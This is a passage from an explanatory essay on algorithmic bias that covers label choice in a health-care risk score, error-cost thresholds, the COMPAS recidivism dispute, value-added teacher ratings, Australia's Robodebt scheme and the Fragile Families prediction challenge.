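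The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84% when calculated from the counts in the original paper. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the reduction as 86%.

This test used past data, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received help. When the paper came out, the researchers were still working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better measure of health that they hoped to include in a future version of the algorithm.

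Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that better labels can fix label bias without new statistical techniques. In this case, better labels were already available because insurance claims list diagnoses as well as costs. CarCorp, the company that wanted to predict car dealers' decisions, didn't have the labels it needed because few dealers had reported their decisions.

### A test for label choice bias

 

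Two of the study's four researchers, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, later wrote a guide with four coauthors for organizations that want to check their own algorithms. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, distinguish an algorithm's ideal target, which is what it should predict, from its actual target. Their test for label choice bias starts with someone stating the ideal target, which depends on the decision the algorithm informs. The analyst then does the following:

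1. Sort people by score into bins, such as percentiles.
2. Calculate the average of the ideal target in each bin, separately for each group.
3. Compare the groups at the same score, with a statistical test at the cut-off if a graph doesn't settle the matter.

If one group has greater needs at the same score, its members must be in greater need to get the same help. Unlike Coston's check, this test needs data on something close to the ideal target, and those data can also be flawed. The playbook recommends trying several measures because patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. The same is true of a blood pressure reading. If Black patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, counting diagnoses probably understates how sick they are, so the real gap at the hospital may have been larger than one condition.

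The playbook draws on work with dozens of organizations and reports that label choice bias was more common than poor performance on a well-chosen target. One partner, a large academic medical center, was worried about the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who should see a doctor first. The index depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as urgency. Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for those conditions in the records. The index caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

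Another partner wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with poorly controlled diabetes. It trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, rather than following the common approach of treating untested patients as having normal blood sugar. It then used the model to score everyone else and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. Early results suggested that the model was finding more patients of color and more people from poorer neighborhoods. These examples show that the problem extends beyond one product, but they come from organizations that chose to work with the people who wrote the playbook, so they cannot show how common it is across health care.

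### What other researchers found

Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from releasing the hospital's records, so they published synthetic data with similar statistical patterns. Other researchers have used these data to study possible repairs.

A hospital that buys an algorithm may be unable to change what the algorithm predicts. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) found that removing features can help in that situation. They trained two models to predict future cost, one using all 150 available features and the other using 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the program had, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

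Extra information normally improves a prediction, but information that helps a model predict cost can make its score a worse guide to illness. For example, if two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, the one who lives next to a clinic will probably cost more than the one who lives an hour away. But the patient who lives farther away received three diagnoses despite seeing doctors less often, and may well have other illnesses that nobody has found. Living near a clinic then goes with higher cost and less illness, so including it in the model raises the scores of patients who tend to be less ill.

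Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the target variable, *Z* the feature in question and *X* the other features. If the prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives predictions of *Y* that are at least as good whenever

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*).

A builder should drop the feature if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the target and falls as the true outcome rises, or the reverse. But a builder without data on the true outcome has to make an assumption about the left-hand side.

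Choosing a better target may not take much data. In September 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* described AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets. Its developers applied it to the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and reported that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased.

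Researchers who reject other common complaints about health algorithms have also accepted the original finding. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven disputed algorithms and argued that popular remedies, such as screening every racial group at the same rate, can harm patients in every group. But they agreed that cost is a poor proxy for health needs and that predicting it had diverted help from sicker Black patients to healthier White ones.

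However, this case is a poor guide to health algorithms in general. According to TechTarget, the researcher Siddique and her team found in a systematic review that many clinical algorithms, including some that use race, reduce disparities.

### What regulators did

New York State's financial services superintendent and health commissioner responded immediately, writing on October 25, 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

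Under federal law, a practice with a disparate impact can be legal if it is necessary for a legitimate purpose, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose too. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), Auerbach, Liang and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists and applied it to the hospital's algorithm. They split the data in half at random, trained a new model on one half to predict chronic conditions, and compared it with the original on the other half. They did this seven times and used the median *p*-value, which makes it harder for an analyst to get a desired result by choosing a favorable split.

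Both algorithms selected about 3% of patients. Averaged over the seven splits, the Black patients selected by the original algorithm had 6.5 chronic conditions and the White patients had 5.1. The new model selected sicker patients in both groups and almost closed the gap, with averages of 7.6 and 7.4. The median *p*-value was 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues also found strong evidence that the gap could shrink by 64% without loss of accuracy for either group.

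The researchers measured accuracy by how sick the selected patients were. A hospital could reply that its purpose was to find expensive patients, and the new target would serve that purpose less well. In the original label experiments, the top group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1% when the target changed from cost to chronic conditions. A regulator or court would have to decide what the program is for before anyone could use the statistics to settle that dispute.

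New York's Department of Financial Services has since told insurers to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. Consumer Reports said this was the first time a state had made the duty explicit. But the guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not algorithms that choose patients for extra care.

The US Department of Health and Human Services has set requirements on bias in clinical algorithms, but researchers have not agreed on how to meet them. Michael Cary of Duke University and his coauthors reviewed 109 articles and found many ways to reduce bias but no consensus on a best practice for health care organizations.

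## How the designer decides which errors matter most

Even with a well-chosen target, a model makes mistakes. A hospital that predicted chronic conditions instead of costs would still have missed some patients who later fell ill and selected others who stayed well. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the designer also has to decide how bad each kind is when defining success.

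### From error costs to a threshold

The best threshold follows from those two costs. Let *r* be a calibrated score, so that a case with score *r* turns out to be positive with probability *r*. Let *a* be the cost of a false positive and *b* the cost of a false negative. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − *r*, so it costs (1 − *r*)*a* on average. Leaving it alone costs *rb* on average. Flagging is cheaper when

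(1 − *r*)*a* < *rb*, or *r* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, and the lender's three-to-one ratio gives 0.25, which is why 0.25 did better than 0.5 in the loan example.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general rule that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Detaining a defendant before trial has a cost even when the decision is correct, so the judge's risk threshold becomes the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%.

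### Screening calls about child abuse

O'Neil illustrates this choice with a California group that wanted a model to screen calls about children in danger. The calls came from teachers, doctors, neighbors and relatives, and the group had too few caseworkers to follow up on all of them. A false positive would mean investigating a family with no severe abuse, which at worst could lead to the child being taken away. A false negative would mean that nobody visited an abused child. O'Neil asks, "How many false positives would you give for one false negative?"

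If the answer is nine, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. To see the effect of other answers, suppose 1,000 calls come in. A calibrated model gives 400 of them a score of 2%, 300 a score of 6%, 200 a score of 15%, 80 a score of 40% and 20 a score of 75%. That makes 103 abused children in all. Suppose also that an investigation always finds abuse where it exists.

| Needless investigations as bad as one missed case | Threshold | Calls investigated | Abused children found | Needless investigations | Abused children missed |
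|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 88 |
| 3 | 25% | 100 | 47 | 53 | 56 |
| 9 | 10% | 300 | 77 | 223 | 26 |
| 19 | 5% | 600 | 95 | 505 | 8 |
| 99 | 1% | 1,000 | 103 | 897 | 0 |

The 20 families with the highest scores are investigated whatever the ratio. The choice of ratio matters to families with scores of 40% or less. Raising it from 9 to 19, for example, means investigating 300 more families to find 18 more abused children, with about 16 needless investigations for each additional child found.

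These families may not be representative of the public. O'Neil points out that the authorities usually have far more information about families who are poor, belong to a minority or have been homeless or on welfare. A model can raise a family's score only by using its records, so families with long records would probably fill the upper bands. Abused children in families the state knew little about would be more likely to be among the 26 missed.

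A limited budget implies a weighting of errors even if nobody states one. If the agency can afford only 100 visits, it will investigate the calls scored 40% and above and ignore those scored 15%. That is the right policy only if a missed case is between 1.5 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless investigation. Someone at the agency might find that weighting shocking, but would have to do the arithmetic to notice it.

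The table also treats every needless investigation as equally harmful. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the usual assumptions in evaluating predictive models. Their example is two people wrongly refused a loan, one for education and the other for a vacation home, whose refusals would count as equally harmful. Needless investigations can differ even more in harm, since one may end after a short visit and another may lead to a child's removal from home.

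The designers could train the model to estimate probabilities and leave the threshold for later, although O'Neil says they must answer her question in order to train it. They could also build their answer into the objective function by counting each abused child nine times. A family with a 10% risk would then score 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the agency would investigate the same families as before, but a caseworker might well read a score of 0.5 as an even chance of abuse. Keeping the weighting out of the score makes it easier to see and change. It also suits O'Neil's view of the data scientist as a "translator of ethical decisions into code" who should leave those decisions to others.

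O'Neil contrasts this with an Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments. The system treated each person's income as steady throughout the year, though it often varied. The number of letters to recipients rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month. She argues that the government had optimized the system to save money and gave little attention to false positives, which harmed the people who got the letters.

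### The COMPAS dispute

People who agree on how much weight to give each kind of error may still disagree about how errors should be divided between groups. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article about the risk scores that officials in American courts were using at every stage from setting bond amounts onward. *Machine Bias* concentrated on COMPAS, the score that Coston later tested, and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. The next day, in mathbabe's *ProPublica report* (2016), O'Neil called the article exciting and noted that her forthcoming book covered the same class of models.

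ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and looked up their later arrests. The reporters compared error rates for 7,214 defendants whom they believed they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged.

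| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

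In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races, since about six in ten flagged defendants of each race had a new arrest. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion from 5,278 of the defendants. In the low band, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. The criminologists also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial.

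Northpointe complained that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and ignored the difference in re-arrest rates. The reporters had taken the cut-off from Northpointe's user guide, which said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* adds that flagging only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be flagged. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, the reporters still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

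ProPublica's reply also wrongly said that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows the opposite, with rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. ProPublica had cited the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. That ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but the white defendants started from lower odds.

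Both sides also missed a mistake in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica kept anyone it could follow for two years and anyone re-arrested within two years. People scored after April 1, 2014 were therefore included only if they had been re-arrested, and 998 of them were. Without them, the re-arrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. But the flag becomes less informative, because the share of flagged defendants with a new arrest falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics.

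### Why the error rates could not match

ProPublica and Northpointe were mostly describing the same numbers correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of equality they wanted are usually incompatible. The proof is an identity that holds for any group and any model that flags people:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

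The identity comes from counting. In a group of 1,200 people with a base rate of 50%, 600 have the outcome. A model with an FNR of 0.35 flags 65% of them, or 390. If its PPV is 0.6, those 390 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 260 of the 600 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 43%.

In a second group, the PPV and FNR are the same but the base rate is lower, at 40%. The model correctly flags 312 of the 480 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 208 of the other 720, a false positive rate of 29%. Nobody has treated the groups differently, and flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have the outcome. But people without the outcome are 50% more likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

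Unless the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly, the designer has to give up equality in PPV, false positive rates or false negative rates. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 29% with the same PPV, the model would have to miss 57% of its members who have the outcome, instead of 35%. With the COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%. In the example, both error rates could instead match if a flag meant a 69% risk in one group and 60% in the other. Chouldechova suggests that letting a flag mean different risks may sometimes be better, and that a court could do this by using different cut-offs for different groups.

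The base rates in this dispute are arrest rates, which may not reflect how often people in each group commit crimes. The identity would also hold for true crime rates, but the conflict could be larger or smaller.

### Choosing between the measures

Applying the same risk threshold to everyone seems fair. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) tested this rule on the Broward County data, using their own model of violent re-arrest. Detaining the riskiest 30% of defendants meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it meant detaining 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps are to be expected when more people in one group have high risks. To equalize error rates, a court would have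 to release some people while detaining others who were less dangerous.

Officials can treat equal scores equally and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the official jails anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. Lenders can discriminate in a similar way by scoring people on their neighborhood alone and ignoring their income.

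Error rates matter because a flag can change how a person is treated. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule under which a flag raises a sentence from the minimum to the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the sentence range multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With a range of twelve months and the COMPAS rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Those Black defendants would have reason to object even if the flag were equally accurate for both races.

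A single threshold for everyone is best only if an error does the same harm whoever suffers it, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm. If a detention does half as much harm as a crime in one group and 60% as much in another, their rule gives thresholds of 50% and 60%. A single threshold is a sensible default where the harms are similar and the labels are sound, but the designer cannot establish either condition mathematically.

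Courts may disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the threshold for flagging a defendant somewhere between 28% and about 6%. In Barenstein's corrected data, 27% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants with low scores were arrested again. A court that accepted the highest estimates would flag even the average defendant whom COMPAS rates low-risk.

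### Whether an algorithm can be neutral

These choices help test O'Neil's claim that no algorithm is morally neutral. She also says that every algorithm has a central ethical dilemma, though some dilemmas are much easier than others. Caleb Watney thinks the moral weight lies in how people use an algorithm. He compares algorithms to hammers and says that a wrongful imprisonment is just as tragic whether the bias behind it is human or algorithmic.

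Watney is right that the same score can deserve very different moral judgments depending on how it is used. Suppose the child-abuse model gives a family a score of 15%. If the agency sends an investigator, a false positive could put the family through an ordeal. If it offers free childcare, a false positive costs the price of the childcare, so a much lower threshold would make sense. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between scores that lead to harsher penalties and a federal score intended to guide support for people on supervision, where being labeled high-risk may benefit them.

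But COMPAS supports O'Neil's side. Northpointe sold courts more than a probability. It chose what to predict, divided the scores into low, medium and high, and told agencies which bands usually attract attention. A judge who sees the word "high" is therefore seeing the company's decision about how much risk is too much.

The disagreement between Watney and O'Neil matters less for policy than it first appears. Watney wants the strictest rules where governments use algorithms to take away people's liberty, and worries far less about dating apps. That is a good way to decide which algorithms to regulate. O'Neil's argument is more useful once a regulator has picked one, because it focuses on the target, the cut-off and the consequences of each error.

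### What fairness costs

O'Neil expects companies to resist such scrutiny because monitoring is expensive and because, she argues, being nondiscriminatory on any reasonable definition will generally reduce profit. She cites a paper by Moritz Hardt and others that calculated how much profit a lender would lose under several fairness rules. A company that adopted such a rule on its own would be at a disadvantage, so she wants laws that bind all its competitors too.

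If a company has already found the most profitable rule, adding a constraint cannot raise its profit and may lower it, by an amount that depends on the constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss in public safety, rather than profit, by comparing rules that each detained 30% of the Broward County defendants. Requiring equal detention rates for both races raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the safest rule. The estimated increase in violent crime was 7% when the rule required equal false positive rates, and 4% when it required equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions.

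These estimates come from 3,377 defendants in one county. The researchers selected people by much the same rule that Barenstein later criticized, so violent re-arrest was probably less common than in their data. The order of the three results is more reliable than the exact percentages, and none of them shows what a bank or an employer would lose.

A company that has not found the best rule may be able to reduce a disparity without giving anything up. In the case of the health algorithm, a model that predicted illness instead of cost chose sicker patients in both groups and almost closed the racial gap. O'Neil's claim, which she qualifies with "generally", is therefore more accurate for well-designed models than for badly designed ones.

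Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, replying to O'Neil, argued that competition would gradually correct models that are simply wrong, because a bank loses money when it refuses people who would have repaid. This gives the bank a reason to look for mistakes that reduce its profit, but not to consider how a refusal harms the applicant.

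## What a model leaves out

The calculations so far have taken the lender's two features as given. Of the 100 past borrowers who had higher incomes but had missed a household bill, 30 defaulted, so the model gives anyone like them a score of 0.3. Suppose half of the 100 had a steady job, which the lender didn't record. Five of those 50 defaulted (10%), compared with 25 of the other 50 (50%). The model would still give a new applicant in this group a score of 0.3, with or without a steady job.

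The score is calibrated, since 30% of the people who get it default, but it is too high for the half with steady jobs and too low for the other half. If a default costs three times as much as a lost customer, the lender should refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%, so it refuses all 100 and loses 70 customers who would have repaid. If it knew who had a steady job, it would lend to those 50 and refuse the rest. It would then have five defaults and 25 lost customers, which together cost as much as 40 lost customers instead of 70.

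Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate this kind of error from mistakes in fitting the model. If *Y* is the outcome, *X* the features and *f*(*X*) the prediction, the average squared error is

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

They call the first term on the right irreducible error. It measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical features, and no algorithm can reduce it unless the features or the outcome change. The other term, learning error, measures how far the predictions are from the true average outcome for each set of features.

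For the 100 borrowers, the learning error is zero and the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Recording their jobs would lower the irreducible error to 0.17, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5. Knowing the jobs would therefore remove less than a fifth of the squared error, even though it would change half of the lender's decisions.

### Missing facts and missing aims

Often nobody has recorded the relevant fact in a form a model can use. A doctor may see a test result that arrives during the appointment, and a social worker may hear something important in a phone call. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such facts "model unobservables".

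In other cases an organization has the fact and leaves it out, sometimes for good reasons. Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that a risk score for defendants awaiting trial recently stopped counting old missed court dates. An old bankruptcy may still help predict default, but dropping it reflects a moral judgment about how long a past failure should count against a person.

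A model can also include every relevant fact and still leave out one of the decision-maker's aims. A judge deciding whether to detain someone may care about the defendant's well-being, or about a child who depends on the defendant, while the model predicts only re-arrest or a missed court date. A college has broader purposes than admitting the students who will get the best grades. This problem is usually called omitted payoff bias, the term Mitchell and colleagues use. Adding features cannot fix it, because a model that predicts grades perfectly still doesn't measure the college's other aims.

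### How value-added models score teachers

The teacher ratings that O'Neil criticizes can suffer from all of these omissions. A value-added model tries to estimate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test scores. A National Research Council definition, which *Making Value-Added Inferences from Large-Scale Assessments* quotes, says that these models use earlier test scores and other data to "adjust for preexisting differences among students". A simple version is the regression

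*A*ᵢₜ = *βA*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *γX*ᵢ + *μ*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

*A*ᵢₜ is pupil *i*'s test score this year, and *A*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is last year's. *X*ᵢ is other recorded facts about the pupil, which often include poverty, disability and whether the pupil is still learning English. *μ*ⱼ is the teacher's value-added, and *ε*ᵢₜ is everything else that affected the score. In effect, the model predicts each pupil's score from the recorded facts, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the class.

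"Everything else" includes a pupil's illness on the day of the test or a year of private tutoring. Some of these effects average out over a large class, but a disruptive classmate or nearby building work affects everyone at once, and the model attributes the effect to the teacher. If a principal gives the most difficult children to the teacher who handles them best, that teacher's rating will also be too low unless last year's scores and the other recorded facts reflect the difficulty.

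Even without such problems, a small class makes a teacher's rating noisy. Suppose pupils' test scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, the unexplained part of a pupil's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and teachers' real effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a class of 25, the noise in the average is 0.5/√25, or 0.1, as large as the real differences between teachers. The correlation between a teacher's ratings in two successive years would then be 0.5. Only a little over 40% of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year would be there again the next, even if nobody's teaching had changed. Many models therefore shrink each estimate toward the average, in this case by half. This makes extreme ratings rarer but adds no information about the teacher.

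Actual ratings were about this unstable or worse. Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues reported in 2009 that year-to-year correlations in Florida ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary school teachers and from 0.3 to 0.7 for those in middle school. In a 2010 study for the US Department of Education, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated that comparing a teacher with the average would produce error rates of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. In her TED talk, O'Neil describes a cruder check by Gary Rubinstein, a mathematics teacher. He found 665 New York teachers with two ratings for the same year, for example because they taught the same subject to two grades. When he plotted one rating against the other, the points looked almost random.

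### The statisticians' warning and a dismissed teacher

Wasserstein (2014), in *ASA Statement on Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, suggests that these models had spread partly because people considered them more objective than other information about teachers. The board of the American Statistical Association adopted its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) in April of that year. The statement asked for every estimate to come with a measure of its precision, warned that the models typically measure correlation rather than causation, and reported that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. Teachers can matter a good deal even if their share of the variation is small. In the example above, they account for 1% of it, but replacing a weak teacher with a strong one would still raise a whole class's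 scores.

In its statement on value-added models, the American Statistical Association said it neither promoted nor condemned particular uses. Opponents of the ratings often cite the statement as a rejection of any use of value-added to hold schools and teachers accountable, but the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes that reading. The American Educational Research Association went further in a later statement and cautioned against using the models for high-stakes decisions about educators.

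Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., lost her job because of such a rating. EWA's *One Teacher Feels Impact of ‘Value-Added’ Evaluations* reports that her supervisor had described her as creative and motivating, and that an assistant principal had urged her to share her techniques with colleagues. The district counted classroom observations as well as value-added scores, but her good observations could not make up for her pupils' test results.

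More than half of Wysocki's pupils had come from another elementary school. This could matter because, according to Education Week (2012), some Washington teachers were at risk of receiving pupils whose previous scores were falsely high. Suppose that half of a class arrives with scores inflated by 0.5, and that *β* is 0.8. The model's prediction for the class average is then too high by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2, and the teacher's rating falls by the same amount. With the spread of teacher effects assumed above, an average teacher would look worse than about 97% of colleagues. Nobody has proved that this happened to Wysocki, but the regression could not have detected it because it has no term for cheating at another school.

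The district's calculations also contained errors. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that they affected 44 of the 440 Washington teachers with value-added ratings for the 2012–13 school year. Half of the 44 ratings were too low and half were too high. The district had fired one teacher as a result and was trying to reinstate that person. Teachers in Houston later went to court because they had no way to check their own scores.

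### The economists' defense

The strongest evidence in favor of value-added comes from the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff. In two papers published in 2014, they linked a large school district's records to tax records for more than one million children. To test for bias, they looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. When a highly rated teacher arrived, scores rose by about as much as the ratings predicted, which should not have happened if high ratings only reflected easy pupils.

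They also followed the pupils into adulthood. Having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. The economists estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or about $9,000 per pupil in a class of 28.

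Jesse Rothstein repeated the test in North Carolina and found that changes of teacher were correlated with changes in pupils' prior preparation, which would make the ratings look less biased than they are. Chetty and his coauthors disputed his interpretation. Even if they are right, their results don't justify Washington's use of the scores, because ratings can be correct on average across thousands of teachers even when each one is mostly luck. Chetty's team also drew its data largely from years when little depended on the ratings, and acknowledged that high stakes might encourage cheating or teaching to the test, which would make the ratings less informative.

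### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

A procedure that uses no training data can also leave out something important. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the debt recovery system that O'Neil cites as an example of neglected false positives, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a fixed rule to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It compared annual income in tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax records did not show. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights.

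Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. The rule spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) She is correctly paid A$600 in each fortnight without work. With an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$150, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

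The annual total in this example is correct, but it doesn't show when the person earned the money. Centrelink often had that information already, because recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The same rule would have given the right result for a person with a steady wage, so the errors affected people with casual or seasonal work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits.

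In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way would not be consistent with the law.

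The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding about A$750 million and cancelling debts it had not yet collected. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the commission's evidence led the claimants to challenge the earlier settlement.

Watney pointed out that all the concrete harms in O'Neil's essay, including this one and the teacher ratings, came from governments. He blamed poor incentives and public procurement more than algorithms. Robodebt partly supports him, since welfare recipients could not switch to another provider. But a private lender that averaged a fruit picker's income over the year would make the same mistake, and a rejected applicant might never learn why.

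### A test of whether more variables help

Washington's model and Robodebt both used few facts about each person, so an obvious remedy is to collect more. The Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested how much this could help. It gave researchers data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Each family had 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. For half of the families, the researchers also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

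The organizers scored 160 teams by *R*², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best results were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. The best models predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

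The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the task or the data limited their accuracy more than any team's lack of skill did.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data, concentrating on children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, who got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this move. His mother ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

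Lola's grade average was 3.75, much higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbor got her ready for school, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better one. The survey could have asked about such people but didn't. Hennessey's average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71. When the survey asked about her mother, she had answered "not very close," the lowest of four options, and the model treated her like every other child who gave that answer. In the interview, she described physical fights and her mother calling the police.

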